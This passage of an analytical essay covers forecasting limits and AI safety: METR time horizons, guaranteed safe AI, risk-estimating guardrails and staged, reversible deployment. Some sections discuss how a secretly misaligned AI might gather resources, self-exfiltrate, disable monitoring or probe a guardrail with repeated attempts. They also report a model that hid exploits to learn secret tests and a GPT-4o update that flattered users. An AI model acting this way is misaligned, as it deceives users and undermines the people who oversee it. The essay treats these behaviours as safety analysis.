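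*HaM-World* (2026) tested how far ahead such a controller should plan. The controller observed the real state after every action and normally planned six steps ahead. When the researchers changed only the number of steps, the best results on four simulated tasks came from planning 6 to 14 steps ahead. With 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with six, and planning took over three times as long.

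A short planning window can miss rewards that lie beyond it, so many controllers also score the state at the end of the window. Chess programs, for example, look some moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. Such a score summarises the distant future without predicting the moves that lead there, but it has to be right on average. If a company scores every plan by next quarter's revenue, better short-range planning will only help it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

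Even a perfect forecast of the distant future would not improve some decisions. *How long is long enough?* (2024), on scheduling energy storage, defines a forecast window as long enough if nothing that happens after it can change the best decision now. If a battery should be full tomorrow night regardless of next week's prices, those prices cannot affect when its owner should charge it today. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) likewise identifies a window length beyond which knowing more about future prices adds no profit.

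People pursue many long-term goals by measuring progress and adjusting as they go. A government can spend thirty years reducing road deaths without predicting what cars or roads will be like at the end, because it can count deaths every year and change the rules. Being able to pursue a distant goal reliably is therefore not evidence of being able to predict the distant future.

### When feedback fails

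Feedback cannot repair an irreversible loss, so the controller has to predict such losses before it acts or avoid actions that could cause them. Even a 1% risk at each step adds up to a large risk over 100 steps.

Delayed signals cause a different failure, in which the controller keeps acting while harm builds up unseen. Starting in the 1940s, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer and found that the mothers of seven had taken the drug. Doctors had observed its effects on pregnancies for decades, but the cancers appeared only when the daughters were in their teens or early twenties.

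A controller also cannot correct effects that nobody measures. If officials monitor an AI tutor only through mathematics scores, they can adjust it when scores fall but will not notice if pupils gradually give up sooner on hard problems. Monitoring can even make this worse, because each adjustment favours the measured outcome. Feedback from the first schools to adopt the tutor also misses effects that appear only when every school has it, such as higher university admission thresholds.

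### Two meanings of "long horizon"

When people say that AI systems are getting better at long-horizon work, they usually mean that the systems can finish longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own.

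METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, agents would reach tasks that take a person a working year in about 20 months.

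The trend is better established than any single figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

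Completing a task that would take a person a working week is different from forecasting events a week ahead. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. An agent that writes faulty code can run it and see the error within seconds, and nothing outside the task changes the code in the meantime. Agents also typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week's task may take them a day or less.

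An agent that gets better at correcting its errors can complete longer tasks without getting better at foresight. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its steps. If it never notices these mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.6%. If it finds and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance rises to 61%. It can now complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, though it predicts the effects of each step no better.

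Training has favoured tasks with quick feedback. Developers reward a model when its code passes a test or its mathematical answer is correct, and can repeat this millions of times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that such training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Long-range policy forecasting is also hard to train this way, because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to confirm.

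Even in research at AI companies, feedback is slower and success is less clear than in METR's tests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task lengths estimated from METR's trend, at 80% reliability, are 33 times those OpenAI's agents manage in practice. The agents are improving quickly by either measure, but the gap shows how much the length of task they can complete depends on the kind of task.

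Growth in task length is some evidence of better planning, since an agent that could not foresee the results of its actions at all would waste too many attempts, but it is only weak evidence about foresight over years. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of measles than less capable ones. A more direct test would give two copies of an agent the same year-long project in a changing environment, such as running a small business. One copy could observe results and revise its plan, while the other would commit to every action at the start. If newer models improved only when they could revise, the progress would have come from feedback rather than longer foresight.

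### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the AI system's behaviour against both. The verifier might prove, for example, that the chance of a violation is below one in a million. This guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out the way harm would occur, the system can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

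The paper sets no general time limit, since how far ahead the world model must predict depends on the specification. "This robot arm must not hit anyone during its shift" requires predictions over hours or less, while "This system must not cause serious harm to society" requires predicting politics and the economy, as well as machines, over decades.

A world model can give a range of possible futures that is sure, or nearly sure, to include what happens, and the verifier can check the worst case in that range, so the model doesn't need to predict a single future. Engineers already do this for machines. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops in 2.5 seconds, after 25 metres. If it always keeps at least that much clear road ahead, and its brakes and sensors work, it will not run into a stationary obstacle. Checking 2.5 seconds ahead is enough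 for a journey of any length, because the car can always stop and a stopped car remains in a safe state.

The best reply to the objection that nobody can forecast far enough to guarantee safety is that a short look-ahead is enough if a safe fallback is always available. This condition is hard to meet for a system that many people depend on. A hospital that has dismissed its night staff because an AI system monitors the patients cannot simply turn the system off. To treat shutdown as a safe fallback, the verifier would need a model of how the hospital would manage without the system.

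Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not directly to the physical world, and that nobody can measure the world in enough detail to support strong guarantees about it. Using wide ranges instead of exact values reduces the need for detail, but a range that reliably contained a country's next ten years would have to include recessions, changes of government and new inventions. In some of these futures, almost any broad specification would fail whatever the AI system did. The verifier could not then approve any action, and might not be able to approve inaction either.

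The proposal therefore looks most useful for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers understand, such as those controlling a power grid, or for properties of software, such as which files a program may change. These are sources of danger, so guarantees about them would be valuable. But such guarantees would not show whether releasing an AI tutor will harm a society in twenty years.

### A guardrail that estimates harm

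*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the risk of another AI's actions. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. When several theories fit the data, the system would average their answers, weighting each theory by its plausibility, so that it would not be confident where the evidence is weak.

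Honest uncertainty is better than an invented confident answer, but it does not reveal distant effects. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 actions, one of which would raise the chance of a disaster within twenty years by 20 percentage points, while the other 99 would have no effect. If nothing known today distinguishes the dangerous action, an honest estimate is that each action adds 0.2 points of risk. A guardrail that blocks actions above a risk threshold therefore cannot stop only the dangerous one, since a threshold of 1 point allows all 100 and a threshold of 0.1 points blocks all 100.

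A guardrail that limits the total chance of harm, without comparing it to the chance if the agent does nothing, can also block harmless actions. If there is a 30% chance of a serious banking crisis somewhere within twenty years whatever the agent does, a 1% limit on that outcome would block even a harmless email. Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, as Bengio and colleagues did in their 2026 paper, removes this background risk from the calculation. However, the guardrail then depends entirely on a difference that becomes harder to estimate as the two futures diverge.

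However, long-term danger often has a short-term sign. If an AI system tries to copy itself to outside servers, a guardrail only has to recognise that this would make the system much harder to shut down, which it can predict within minutes, and not how the system would use those servers ten years later. The same applies to an agent that turns off its own monitoring, or asks for instructions to make a pathogen more contagious. General knowledge about such actions can justify blocking them even though nobody can trace their long-term consequences. This approach works for dangers that people have already thought of, or similar ones, but less well for harm that builds up from ordinary use.

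Limiting the risk of each action is not enough when an agent acts repeatedly. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing a disaster, each action is within a 1% limit, but the combined chance is about 60%. To keep the total near 1%, the guardrail would have to limit each action's risk to about 0.01% or track the risk already taken. Errors in estimates of such small risks are hard to detect, because a tester would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.02% risk.

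An agent could also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts will probably get at least one through. Developers can respond by limiting the number of attempts and investigating when an action is blocked. The guardrail then helps detect harmful behavior as well as block it, and its judgments can draw on the agent's next steps instead of relying only on predictions made in advance.

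### Dangerous systems face the same limits

An AI system that secretly pursued a harmful goal would make the same forecasting errors as anyone else. A plan that depends on particular people making particular decisions over many years would probably fail. Secrecy makes failure more likely, because running experiments and correcting the plan can expose the system.

Suppose a secret plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the system can't retry failed steps, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, the chance rises to 82%. If every failed attempt also has a 30% chance of alerting someone who stops the plan, the chance falls to 47%. Monitoring therefore helps even when nobody can foresee the plan, because each failed attempt that gives the system feedback also risks exposing the plan.

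But a dangerous system doesn't need a detailed long plan, because it could gather money, computing power and access to other machines, which would be useful in many possible futures, and wait for an opportunity. This is receding-horizon control with a harmful goal. Short skill horizons offer little protection against it, because the system can revise its plans as it goes, just as a government can while reducing road deaths over thirty years.

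Short skill horizons do not protect against harm that happens quickly. An AI system can find and exploit a weakness in a computer network within hours, and it can predict results much further ahead than that. METR (2026) observed a minor case of short-range misbehaviour when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a secret set of tests. It did not need to predict far ahead, because it could use what it learned from each submission in the next one.

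Limits on prediction weaken the argument that a superintelligence would calculate a flawless path to power many years in advance. They have little effect on the argument that an AI system could gain power by exploiting opportunities as they arise. They also make safety harder, because defenders cannot count on foreseeing the system's path either.

### Acting without a long forecast

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, which became known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised decision-makers to choose options whose errors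 they could discover early and correct cheaply.

Being able to withdraw a system can be very valuable. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of producing a loss of 50. Its expected value is 8 − 10, or −2, so a government that cannot withdraw it should not go ahead. With the same forecast, if officials could detect the harm and withdraw the system after losing only 5, the expected value would be 8 − 1, or +7.

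Institutions have to plan how to reverse an AI deployment before it begins. A ministry that buys an AI tutor can keep the old teaching materials, sign short contracts and make sure that pupils' records can move to another product. These precautions cost money every year, even if nothing goes wrong. Some releases cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy.

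A staged release gives the system to a small group first and extends it only if the results are acceptable. Rare harms may not appear in a small group. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a stage with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a stage with 30,000 has a 95% chance. Someone still has to recognise that the system caused the harm. If officials choose the first schools or districts at random, each stage also serves as a randomised trial.

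Monitoring works better when officials state in advance which outcome they will measure, what change will count as too large, and what they will then do. Without this commitment, people who have invested in a system can explain away each bad result. But tracking too many outcomes causes false alarms. If a ministry checks 20 outcomes every month and reacts whenever one is two standard errors worse than expected, it will get five or six alarms a year by chance. It needs to either track only a few important outcomes or set stricter limits.

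Software companies provide the clearest evidence that staged testing catches mistakes that forecasts miss. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 that only about a third of the changes they tested in randomised experiments improved the measure they were meant to improve, although experienced staff had expected all of them to help. These experiments measured the effects of small changes over days or weeks, so they support staged release only for effects that are quick and measurable.

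OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows the value of reversibility and the limits of testing. The company had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Automatic tests had given good results, and a trial with a small share of users had missed the problem because it measured whether they were pleased. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no measure of flattery that could block a release. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, which was possible because the previous version was still available.

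Withdrawing a product becomes harder once people are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o had been out for little more than a year, which suggests that the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched, can arise quickly.

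Medicine has the longest record of staged release, since new drugs go through trials of increasing size before approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new treatments that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. For 32% of them, a safety problem after approval led to a withdrawal, a serious new warning on the label or a public safety notice, though only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Continued monitoring therefore found harms that the trials had missed, and regulators could usually respond without removing the drug.

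If a harm from an AI model took four years to detect, developers would have replaced the model long before then. Regulators could still learn about features that successive models share, such as a tendency to give pupils answers, but only if someone had kept measuring the same outcomes across all versions.

Institutions also often fail to carry out such plans. In 2007, the ecologist Carl Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts to manage fisheries and rivers through deliberate experiments and monitoring, a method he had helped develop. Most never reached the experimental stage, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He attributed the failures to insufficient funding for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work. Competition is a further obstacle for AI releases, because a company that waits for the results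 of one stage may lose customers to a rival that does not.
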